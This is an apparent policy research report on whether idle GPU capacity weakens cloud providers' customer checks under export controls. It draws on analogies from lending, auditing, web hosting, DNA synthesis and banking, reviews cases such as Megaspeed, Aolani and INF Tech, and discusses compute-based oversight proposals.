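One explanation is that the mix of applicants changes. In a slow market, many people who apply to a lender have already been turned down elsewhere, so the lender has more reason to check them closely. In a boom, most applicants are new, and approving them without close checks is less risky. By this logic, a glut of computing capacity might make GPU clouds more suspicious, because a customer who comes to a weak provider when better ones have space may have failed the better providers' checks.

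A mortgage lender loses money if it picks a bad borrower, but a GPU cloud that collects its rent in advance loses money on a bad customer only if the authorities or its business partners find out about the misuse. Mortgage lenders rejected a smaller share of applicants in areas where they sold more of their loans within a year, which passed the risk to someone else. GPU clouds are closer to those lenders, since most of the harm from a bad customer falls on other people.

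The study found much weaker effects among prime lenders, whose customers had good credit histories. More competition made no significant difference to these lenders' rejection rates. Borrowers with a public credit record are easier to judge, and so are well-known companies that rent chips. A glut would probably not weaken the checks on these companies much, and weaker checks on them would do little harm.

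A bank's finances affect how much risk it takes. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), the economist Michael Keeley studied large American banking companies in the 1970s and 1980s, when states and the federal government were removing limits on competition. Those limits had made a banking licence valuable, and a bank that failed would lose its licence. Keeley estimated the licence's value from the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value. Banks with a lower ratio held less capital against losses. They also paid more interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them riskier.

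Keeley's finding supports the earlier argument that owners with little to lose take more risks. The banks' situation was closer to a glut than the one in the mortgage study because their profits were falling, although they were not necessarily short of customers. The risks were financial, such as thin capital, so the study doesn't show that these banks became less careful about who their customers were. Federal deposit insurance also let weak banks keep borrowing from small savers, who had no reason to worry. Neoclouds have no such insurance, and their lenders can refuse to lend more.

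### Where competition improved behaviour

Some research finds that competition makes firms behave better. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study in which firms under competitive pressure committed less misconduct, spent more on safety, and had fewer injuries. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but the effect was significant only when they faced real competition, presumably because customers could switch to a competitor.

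This need not contradict the New York study. Customers who dislike what a firm has done can punish it by leaving, but drivers with dirty cars want a lenient garage, just as a front company would want a lenient GPU cloud. The cloud's honest customers could leave in protest, but only if they knew about the front company and cared.

The theoretical paper *Competition and Misconduct* argues that a market with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction in the people who would have to carry it out. Some neoclouds do have niches, such as customers with sensitive data, for whom strict checks may be a selling point. The second condition is more doubtful, because skipping a question about a company's owners is unlikely to upset a salesperson much.

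### Who pays the auditor?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who usually reported what the plants wanted. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in which they and the state regulator randomly picked about half of 473 plants and changed this arrangement for them.

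The plants in the experimental group could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, perhaps because they no longer expected a clean report however much they polluted.

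Because the experiment assigned plants at random, it is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons of garages or rating agencies. But it tested several changes together, so it can't show how much assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would have achieved without the repeat measurements. It also didn't vary the auditors' workload. It shows that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report, which would matter for GPU clouds mainly if they used outside auditors. An engineer can measure smoke again the next week, but it is harder to recheck whether someone in Hangzhou secretly owns a Singapore company, and there may be no second measurement to compare with the first answer.

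### Web hosts and domain registrars

Companies that rent out ordinary web servers or sell internet addresses are technically the most similar to GPU clouds. Like GPU clouds, they sign up customers online, mostly know only what customers tell them, and earn a little from each one. Nearly all their customers are honest, but a small minority run phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. These customers value a provider that checks little and reacts slowly to complaints.

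*INFERMAL* (2024) examined which domain registrars attract abusers. KOR Labs, a French research company, conducted the study with funding from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. A registration fee one dollar lower was associated with 49 percent more malicious registrations, and strict registration requirements with 63 percent fewer. These are correlations, but they suggest that price cuts attract abusers even if the checks stay the same. In a GPU glut, low prices might similarly attract fraudsters and people with stolen cards, but a developer that can't legally rent would care less about the price.

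In *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (2018), Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues examined phishing at 45,358 hosting companies and found that structural factors, such as a company's size and type of business, explained 84 percent of the differences in abuse counts. A high count therefore doesn't prove that a host is careless, and a regulator who ranked GPU clouds by their number of suspicious customers would mostly be ranking them by size. The study also found that among 105 otherwise similar hosts, the more expensive ones had less abuse.

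Strict checks can keep abusive customers away from one seller, but those customers can move to any other seller that is easier to deal with. In December 2009 the organisation that runs China's ".cn" addresses began to demand identity and business documents from people who registered them. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) found that spammers soon stopped registering new .cn addresses and moved largely to Russia's ".ru".

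Switching providers is harder for a large AI developer than for someone registering domain names. A domain name costs a few dollars, and any registrar can supply thousands. A developer that wants 1,000 connected chips needs a provider with that many free, and moving its data and software takes time. Providers with lax checks may all be full during a shortage but have space during a glut. A glut could therefore make switching GPU clouds more like switching domain registrars, even if no provider changed its checks.

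In 2018, Dutch police seized the servers of MaxiDed, a "bulletproof" hosting company that promised to ignore complaints about its customers. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues used its records to reconstruct how the business worked in *Platforms in Everything* (2019). MaxiDed resold servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, and these made up much of what it offered. It had more servers on offer than its customers used, and its profit margins were very thin.

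So abusive customers needed only an intermediary and a large supply of cheap servers from companies that didn't check who the intermediary's customers were, rather than hundreds of hosts that knowingly tolerated them. MaxiDed's thin margins suggest that customers wouldn't pay much extra for leniency when supply was plentiful. They also mean that even a small increase in costs might have put MaxiDed out of business.

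### DNA synthesis

A customer could use made-to-order DNA to assemble a dangerous virus, so many companies that make it have long compared orders with the genes of known pathogens and checked who is buying, even where no law required it. Several large firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on a common procedure. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity.

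In 2009, two large producers proposed a weaker check, automatic screening against a list, which would have been faster and cheaper than having experts examine suspicious matches. They dropped the idea after criticism and accepted human review, according to Stephen Maurer, a legal scholar who worked with a rival industry group on a stricter code. Many of their largest customers were drug companies and research institutions, which had no use for lax screening and some reason to fear a scandal. Large, reputable customers could have a similar influence on GPU clouds, but a provider may have lost them in a glut.

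Falling prices make screening harder to sustain, even when firms have no idle capacity. The cost of having an expert review an order doesn't fall along with the cost of making DNA, so screening takes up a growing share of the price. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, warned that this would put pressure on firms to stop screening. GPU clouds would face the same pressure if rental prices collapsed, mainly on small orders, where a check already costs a lot compared with the profit.

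In 2023, researchers at MIT tested DNA companies' screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 of them. Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 supplied the fragments. The test shows that a customer who knows how the screening works can get around it, but not that the companies ignored suspicious orders because they wanted the business. Nobody seems to have compared screening at busy DNA firms with screening at idle ones.

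A single lax DNA company could do great harm, because a dangerous order can be small and the customer needs it only once. A large AI developer, by contrast, has to rent for weeks or months, which gives a GPU cloud time to notice what it missed at the start. But DNA companies can examine the product itself, which a GPU cloud usually can't do.

### Banks and money laundering

KYC began with banks, so they should be the best comparison, but direct measurements of how competition affects their money-laundering checks are hard to find, partly because successful laundering leaves no record to count. *Competition and Misconduct* uses money laundering as an example of misconduct that raises profits, but its argument is theoretical. The best-known evidence comes from prosecutions, which cover only banks that were caught.

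Danske Bank's branch in Estonia shows how much business one lax office can attract. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of its foreign customers, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet countries. In 2011 the branch earned about 11 percent of the group's pre-tax profit with about 0.5 percent of its assets. According to the US Department of Justice, the branch attracted these customers by letting them move large sums with little oversight. Danske pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to forfeit $2 billion.

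The branch could take on so many customers because a bank account uses almost no physical capacity. A GPU cloud can rent out only the chips it has, so one careless neocloud can't serve every restricted developer. Several careless ones might serve a good part of them, and each could offer more during a glut.

Neither Danske's branch nor TD Bank appears to have relaxed its checks because it was running out of customers. TD pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said that its managers had held down spending on compliance while the bank was growing and profitable. Its automated system failed to monitor 92 percent of transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024. A fully booked GPU cloud could also limit its checks just to save money.

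Heavy fines can also make banks too strict. After a series of large penalties in the early 2010s, many banks ended relationships with banks in countries they considered risky, often without examining each one closely. The number of active cross-border relationships between banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, according to the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks. Some honest customers lost access to international payments as a result. A GPU cloud with plenty of other buyers might refuse everyone with a Chinese connection because that is cheaper than checking them one by one. A cloud with idle chips would lose income by doing so.

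## How do resellers and subsidiaries hide the final user, and what do known cases show?

Chinese developers have made several large deals to use advanced Nvidia chips outside China, and reporters have traced some of them. In most of these deals, the provider seems to have known who the developer was, broke no rule, and bought the chips because it already had the customer. The deals show strong Chinese demand for foreign computing power, but they are poor evidence that providers with idle chips neglect their checks. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation, is less clear, though idle chips don't seem to explain it either.

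### What each company in the chain knows

Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. A chip might go from Nvidia to a server maker and then to a GPU cloud, which may put it in someone else's building. The cloud rents the chip to a customer, which may be a reseller or a subsidiary of a larger company.

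Each company in the supply chain usually knows only its direct customer. Nvidia knows which server maker bought the chip, the server maker knows which cloud bought the server, and the cloud knows which tenant rents it. Often only the tenant knows who uses the chip. Nvidia also vets its cloud partners, but this doesn't tell it who their tenants' customers are.

Information also becomes less reliable as companies pass it on. If each company correctly describes its customer to its supplier nine times out of ten, the description that reaches Nvidia after three handovers is correct only about 73 percent of the time, even if every company asks for the information.

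Companies often have little reason to ask who the final user is. Tom's Hardware points out that export controls apply mainly when someone sells or ships the hardware, and that they depend on buyers' declarations and on the compliance of companies further down the chain. A server maker that has checked its buyer can reasonably think it has done its part, and the GPU cloud then relies on its tenant in the same way. A restricted developer can therefore end up using the hardware even if every company before the last checked its own customer properly.

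Long chains of resellers and subsidiaries can have innocent explanations. A Chinese company may set up a Singapore subsidiary to sign contracts under local law, and a reseller may offer technical support in the customer's language. A provider that treated every intermediary as suspicious would turn away a lot of ordinary business.

### Shenzhen University and a reseller

In the clearest and smallest known case of a reseller between a provider and its end user, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account from a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. The account gave the university access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The purchase appears in a March 2024 tender document, one of more than 50 from Chinese institutions that Reuters reported on that August.

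At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, $28,000 would rent eight chips for about a month. AWS probably didn't know about the university unless the reseller told it, though it could have found out from the public tender. Searching Chinese procurement notices doesn't depend on a reseller's honesty, but it works only for public bodies that have to publish their purchases.

The deal was legal because US export rules covered shipments of chips, not remote use. It would probably still be legal today, since eight H100s are far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Idle capacity is very unlikely to explain the deal, because H100s were still fairly hard to get in early 2024 and an order of this size makes no difference to Amazon.

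Shenzhen University is not the only Chinese entity to have sought restricted US technology through cloud services. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, counts at least eleven with links to the state.

None of the large cases went through an open marketplace, probably because a developer that needs thousands of connected chips can't get them from scattered sellers. Smaller users could still go through marketplaces, but reporters could rarely trace an anonymous renter with eight chips.

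### INF Tech and Tencent

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of GB200s to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, and Indosat rented them to INF Tech.

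The chips stayed in Jakarta and INF Tech used them over the internet, although some coverage said they had gone to China. Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal.

Indosat knew its customer well. It bought the servers only after securing INF Tech's business, according to PC Gamer's summary of the Journal's investigation. It therefore wasn't trying to fill empty machines, and if anything, the servers were in Indonesia because of INF Tech.

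The same deal would need a US licence today, because it covered 32 racks and a data center outside the United States can offer such customers only four without one. Noah Tan thinks 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. He may be underestimating the chips. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, in about 50 days. A run of 10^26 would take well over a year.

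Tencent's deal was much larger. In December 2025 the Chinese technology company reportedly got access to 15,000 B200 chips through a cloud provider for $1.2 billion. The provider was reportedly Datasection, a Tokyo company that had recently moved from data analysis into AI data centers.

Less is publicly known about this deal than about INF Tech's. Datasection probably knew who the customer was, even if an intermediary signed the contract, because a provider would hardly commit most of a new data center to one customer without finding out. Tan describes such rentals as perfectly legal at the time. Under the November 2026 rule, the service would need a licence.

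Tencent doesn't seem to have paid a large premium for a provider willing to ignore who the final user was. The price comes to $80,000 per chip, or about $3.04 per chip-hour if the contract lasts three years and $1.83 if it lasts five. The B300, a newer chip, rented for $4.55 per hour in November 2025. A low price could mean that the provider was short of buyers, but large customers on long contracts normally get a discount. Datasection is also unlikely to have had thousands of B200s left over, because it was new to the business and the chip was recent.

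### ByteDance and Aolani

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani, the young neocloud that had been renting H100s to it since February 2025. Aolani would own and operate about 500 racks of servers, again made by Aivres.

Aolani fits the pattern of a newly formed company with one large customer. This would worry investigators because the new cluster would have been much larger than the hardware Aolani already owned, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was paying. If the main customer pays for the chips and is their only user, the company that owns them on paper may have little independent say in what happens to them.

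ByteDance was not a hidden user in this case, because both Aolani and Nvidia knew it was the customer. Nvidia had no objection. ByteDance wasn't on the Entity List, so its name alone would not have stopped the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson said the export rules were designed to allow clouds outside the restricted countries, and Aolani told Reuters that it followed the rules.

Aolani also had its customer, ByteDance, before it had acquired the racks for the planned cluster, so it wasn't offering leftover capacity. It isn't clear how much of the cluster Aolani built. The full version would have 125 times the number of racks allowed without a licence, so it would need a licence now. One of Aolani's loans stalled after the licence rule came out.

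ByteDance is the tenant, but it may not be the only user of the chips. The Standard reported that ByteDance planned to use them for its own AI research and to meet demand from its customers around the world. Some of those customers could be businesses that build their own products on ByteDance's models. Aolani would have to ask ByteDance about them, and ByteDance is both a far larger company and Aolani's most important source of income.

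### Megaspeed

Megaspeed registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. It took its present name in March 2023 and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia within about two years. According to Crypto News Navigator, Bloomberg traced at least $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's Nvidia imports up to November 2025, covering 136,000 chips.

Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that Megaspeed passed to a firm called Huang Le Limited in March 2023 and to the newly formed Swiftdata that November. A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address three years later found an interior design firm. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. But C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit networks, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Its investigators couldn't determine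 whether those ties exist, even with time and access to several countries' records.

Megaspeed's management was also hard to identify. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was a director only from March to November 2023. But US and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive when they inspected the company in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). A supplier that checked only the current list of directors could have missed the person running the company.

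**Who used the chips.** The main known customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. That total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it doesn't measure sales.

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists two March 2025 entries for refundable deposits from Apex, $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440, both about $3.45 million per module. In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order for 249 modules from Aivres at $3.2 million each, or about $3.8 million with the extra parts. These prices suggest that a "module" is a full rack of 72 chips and that Alibaba's deposits would have covered most of the cost of the hardware.

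Malaysian company records show that Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations, which gave Alibaba's subsidiary some protection if the deal went wrong. The pledge was still active in November 2026 (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). Anyone who searched those records could have connected Megaspeed to Alibaba long before the story was reported.

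Megaspeed therefore knew it was serving an Alibaba company. Given the deposits, idle capacity is unlikely to explain the largest deals. Reviewers at SemiAnalysis, who identify Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer, could not get access to any of its cloud services for testing (Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *MegaSpeed*). A provider that badly needed customers would normally make it easier to sign up.

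It is less certain what Alibaba did with the computing power. The company runs one of China's largest clouds, so it can rent capacity to others. The records don't identify the final users or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story. The New York Times separately reported that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba and that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba called this groundless, according to Stanciuc's *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (2026). Even if true, the report doesn't show that the laboratory used Megaspeed's chips.

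Investigators suspect that Chinese companies used the chips remotely, which was generally legal before 19 November. They also suspect that some chips physically went to China, which would be smuggling.

The smuggling suspicion rests partly on a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of its known data centers. US officials who inspected a Malaysian site in late 2024 also reportedly found servers still in their boxes (The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*). The servers could have been awaiting shipment to China or a building with enough power, since a lack of power was a common problem at the time. Nvidia carried out several spot checks in 2025 and said it found no evidence of diversion.

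Since November 2023, sending advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has required a US licence. If a subsidiary pays most of the hardware's cost in advance and holds a security interest in it, officials might argue that the subsidiary has effectively bought the chips rather than rented them, though no public ruling has addressed this.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it announced that a US law firm would count its chips and review its compliance. A full count could be quite informative, since it could be compared with the number of chips expected from the import records.

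On 23 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Megaspeed, its parent, four affiliates and Apex to the Entity List. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them. The listing cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing doesn't state that diversion has happened. Alibaba disputes Apex's inclusion. The restrictions may be lighter than usual. *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that trade experts noticed the department had left out a clause that normally blocks some other hardware, such as lower-end graphics cards and high-bandwidth memory.

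Nobody has yet proved that Megaspeed broke a rule, and the criminal investigation is still open.

### One supplier's refusal may not be enough

Megaspeed's records also show how a company refused by one supplier can keep trying through another. The month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, Speedmatrix recorded its order with Aivres for the 249 modules, which would contain nearly 18,000 Nvidia chips. The order suggests Megaspeed still expected to get the chips, but Reuters couldn't establish whether Aivres delivered them, so Nvidia's refusal may have worked.

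Aivres supplied or was due to supply servers in the INF Tech, ByteDance and Megaspeed cases. Its parent company is about one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US put on the Entity List in 2023, according to PC Gamer. A BIS rule of September 2025 extended the list's restrictions to affiliates at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, so a check that looked only for listed companies and their majority-owned subsidiaries would have cleared Aivres. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) explains that under the rule, a significant minority stake was only a reason to investigate further. The US later suspended the rule as part of a truce with China. By December 2026, Nvidia had said it was completing its own review of Aivres and didn't plan to sell to it.

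A more encouraging case is that of Bain Capital's Bridge Data Centres, a landlord that had set aside 68.4 megawatts of capacity for Megaspeed in Malaysia. In February 2026, Bridge told its lenders that it had replaced Megaspeed with Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles, for all of that capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

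This is the only one of these cases in which a company is known to have given up a suspicious tenant, and that company had another tenant for the whole space. That fits the earlier argument that a company loses little by refusing a customer when another is waiting. Bridge still has to rely on its new tenant, Zenlayer, to know the end users, because Zenlayer is a cloud company with its own customers.

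### Did idle capacity cause any of these deals?

The most useful test is whether the provider had the chips before it found the customer. A provider that accepts a doubtful customer when it already owns unsold chips may have relaxed its checks to rent them out. If it orders the chips for a particular customer, idle capacity can't be the reason for the deal, although the provider may still be careless about who that customer is.

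| End user and provider | Chips | Did the provider know the end user? | Did anyone break a rule? | Was idle capacity the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, through a reseller of AWS | Probably a few | Probably not | No sign of it | Very unlikely |
| INF Tech, through Indosat | About 2,300 | Yes | No | No, Indosat bought the servers for this customer |
| Tencent, through a Japanese cloud | 15,000 | Probably | No sign of it | Unlikely |
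| ByteDance, through Aolani | 36,000 planned | Yes, but not necessarily ByteDance's own customers | No sign of it | No, the plan required new servers |
| Alibaba's Apex, through Megaspeed | Uncertain; Megaspeed imported 136,000 in all | It knew Apex; the users beyond Apex are unclear | Unproven; investigation open | Unlikely for the largest deals |

None of the five cases provides good evidence that a shortage of customers weakened a provider's checks. Stricter identity checks alone would not have stopped the INF Tech or ByteDance deals, because the providers already knew the customer's name and the law then allowed them to serve that customer. Under the law in force since November 2026, the same name should lead to a licence application.

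The known cases are skewed toward large orders. Reporters find multibillion-dollar ones through customs records, loan documents and people willing to talk. A neocloud with half its chips idle that rents 500 of them to a shell company would leave much less evidence, so the lack of a well-documented case doesn't show that such deals are rare.

A GPU cloud's customer checks also can't stop smuggling that the cloud itself takes part in. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that US authorities suspect a company behind Thailand's national AI effort of helping to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China. If the suspicion is correct, the company already knew where the servers were going, so someone else would have had to check the company itself.

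### What would show that checks are weakening?

The best evidence that idle capacity weakens customer checks would be a single provider's records from before and after it lost customers. Idle capacity would be a plausible cause if the sales staff stopped asking for ownership documents after the loss, or if the provider began to accept applicants it would earlier have refused. The strongest records would be emails in which managers overruled compliance staff to save a deal. Such records usually come out in enforcement cases, years later.

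Researchers could also compare providers by applying to full and half-empty GPU clouds with the same incomplete company details and recording which ones ask further questions. Nobody seems to have done this. The test would resemble the orders that MIT researchers placed to test DNA companies, but it would also consider how busy each provider was. It wouldn't rely on providers' descriptions of their own procedures.

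Market data could offer an earlier warning. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud loses a large Chinese customer because of the November 2026 rule, and a month later a newly formed Singapore company rents the same chips. The new customer may be genuine, since demand elsewhere was strong in late 2026. But if this happened at many providers, and the new companies had no visible products or staff, it would suggest that the original users had returned under other names. More sales through resellers that refused to identify their clients would also be concerning.

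By 5 December, sixteen days after the rule took effect, no such evidence had become public. Most of the visible changes were in the opposite direction. Asian operators were looking for American customers, and banks were asking borrowers who was using their chips. Malaysia's government said that data centers must comply with the US rules (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)) and was preparing an advisory for operators about the newly listed companies. These responses concern customers already under scrutiny, so they reveal little about how providers treat a small, little-known company.

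There is also no good baseline for measuring a decline in customer checks. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS's enforcement staff were still compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely. They had begun after a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using such chips through an unnamed party in Thailand. If BIS didn't yet have a full list of countries, it probably didn't know how carefully each provider there checked its customers.

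Sixteen days is also far less time than these arrangements usually take to surface. Speedmatrix pledged its equipment to Alibaba's subsidiary in June 2024. Although the pledge was in a public register and US officials were already investigating Megaspeed that year, it took almost two years for a short seller, an investor betting that Nvidia's shares would fall, to draw attention to the connection. If a provider with empty racks accepted a front company in the last week of November 2026, the public might not hear about it until 2028.

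## What would compute-based oversight lose if checks weakened?

A small GPU cloud that stopped checking its customers could not supply enough computing power to train a leading AI model. It could supply plenty to adapt an existing model or run one for a million users, and a larger provider that stopped checking could support much more. The authorities would also have the wrong names for some of the people using the chips, although in late 2026 few laws made much use of customers' identities.

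### Why put the checks in the cloud?

Compute-based oversight means monitoring or regulating AI development by tracking who uses large amounts of computing power. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm in seconds, but a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for weeks. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that chips are easy to detect and count, and that their owner can keep people from using them.

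A few companies also own most of the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*). Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the capacity they use from cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

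Without the clouds' help, a government mostly has to rely on what developers report about themselves. A provider's billing records are a second source. Governments already use other private companies this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and stop some of them from boarding, and banks report suspicious payments. There are far fewer large GPU clouds than banks, and each cloud serves many developers.

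Renting also leaves a government more control than selling does. Once a chip is in China, the United States can't take it back or decide what it does, and many small shipments can add up to a large cluster. A provider can close an account at any time. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a provider can also limit how much each customer uses, because it already measures usage for billing. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds. They expected a ban to push Chinese developers towards chips that the United States couldn't monitor or switch off.

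### The proposals and what became of them

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed full know-your-customer (KYC) checks only for customers whose total computing passed a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models were that large. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better training methods might let a smaller run produce an equally dangerous model.

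Providers would report customers that matched a high-risk profile. Some warning signs come from lists, such as the Entity List, while others require judgement, such as when a customer's director has a post at a research institution in a country of concern, or when a customer requests far more computing power than the leading models need. The government could then order the provider to pause or stop service to them. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme, with fines for providers and possibly rewards for whistleblowers.

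Egan and Heim insisted on real fines because of how US banks had responded to enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the law requiring banks to report certain transactions, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers.

They expected the burden to be light because it would fall mainly on companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have large compliance departments. They didn't have in mind a neocloud with a loan to repay and unrented GPUs.

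*Governing Through the Cloud* followed in March 2024 and gave providers four roles:

- **Security:** protecting models and data from theft.
- **Record keeping:** storing who used how much computing power, so that investigators could later trace a harmful model to its maker.
- **Verification:** checking who customers are and whether their use matches what they have told regulators.
- **Enforcement:** limiting or refusing service to customers who break the rules.

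All but the first depend on having the right name on the account. The paper's proposal also covered domestic customers and companies that train on their own chips, so that nobody could escape oversight by calling the work internal. The paper warned that development could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments took part. Customers could likewise move to another company in the same country if it had idle chips and asked fewer questions.

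Neither proposal became law in full. *Governing Through the Cloud* based its US plan on a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked, and the Department of Commerce never finished its KYC rule. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, helping companies from certain countries train very large models would have been an official warning sign for a cloud. The threshold was 10^26 operations for models whose developers kept them private, according to Perkins Coie. BIS never enforced the rule, and a November 2026 rule removed the control on models, according to Morrison Foerster.

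The November 2026 rule brings back customer checks, and its licence requirement gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a way to stop a service. But BIS describes the rule's purpose as keeping companies from using remote access to get around the limits on chip shipments, and the rule contains no general duty to report training runs. The United States has therefore adopted much of what was meant to restrict Chinese companies but little of what was meant to show who is training what. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that know-your-customer rules for clouds still have support in both parties.

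### Do any thresholds make the provider report?

Several laws impose extra duties on AI developers based on the number of operations in a training run, but none of the main ones requires the GPU cloud to report the run.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Who has to act | Must the cloud report the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | EU guidance on what usually counts as a general-purpose model | Developer | No |
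| 10^25 operations | EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Developer, which must notify the European Commission | No |
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer | No |
| 10^26 operations | US executive order of 2023, now revoked | Developer | A separate proposal would have covered some foreign customers |
| 12,000,000 TPP | November 2026 rule | Data center or chip supplier, which needs a licence | No, though a licence application would reveal the customer |

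The last row measures the speed of the chips, so it applies whether the customer trains a model or does something else with them.

California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' use of it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out these requirements.

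A regulator can still ask for a cloud provider's records during an investigation, even if no law required the provider to send them to anyone beforehand. If a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and didn't tell the European Commission, the provider's invoices would be some of the best evidence against the developer. Weak customer checks would make those invoices less useful.

### Access, visibility and the power to cut off

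Weaker checks could let a restricted user in, hide who is training a model, or make it impossible to shut off the right customer. These problems don't always occur together. INF Tech got thousands of advanced chips under its own name, so anyone with access to the provider's records could have identified it. Shenzhen University probably got only a few, but the American cloud that supplied them may never have known the university was using them.

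If checks weakened, a restricted developer would gain the difference between the chips it could rent and those it could have obtained otherwise. A Chinese developer that fails a check on an order for 1,000 H100s in Malaysia may be able to rent 700 legally, buy Chinese chips or turn to smugglers. A careless provider would save that developer money and time, but the developer's net gain would be less than 1,000 chips. The gain is largest for a developer that needs many connected chips at once, since those are the hardest to get elsewhere.

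Access also matters for users who need very little computing power. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that could help someone make a biochemical weapon take far less computing power than their threshold. Their scheme was not meant to catch these models, and small customers usually get only a light check even when chips are scarce. A glut of chips would therefore change less for these customers than for a large Chinese developer.

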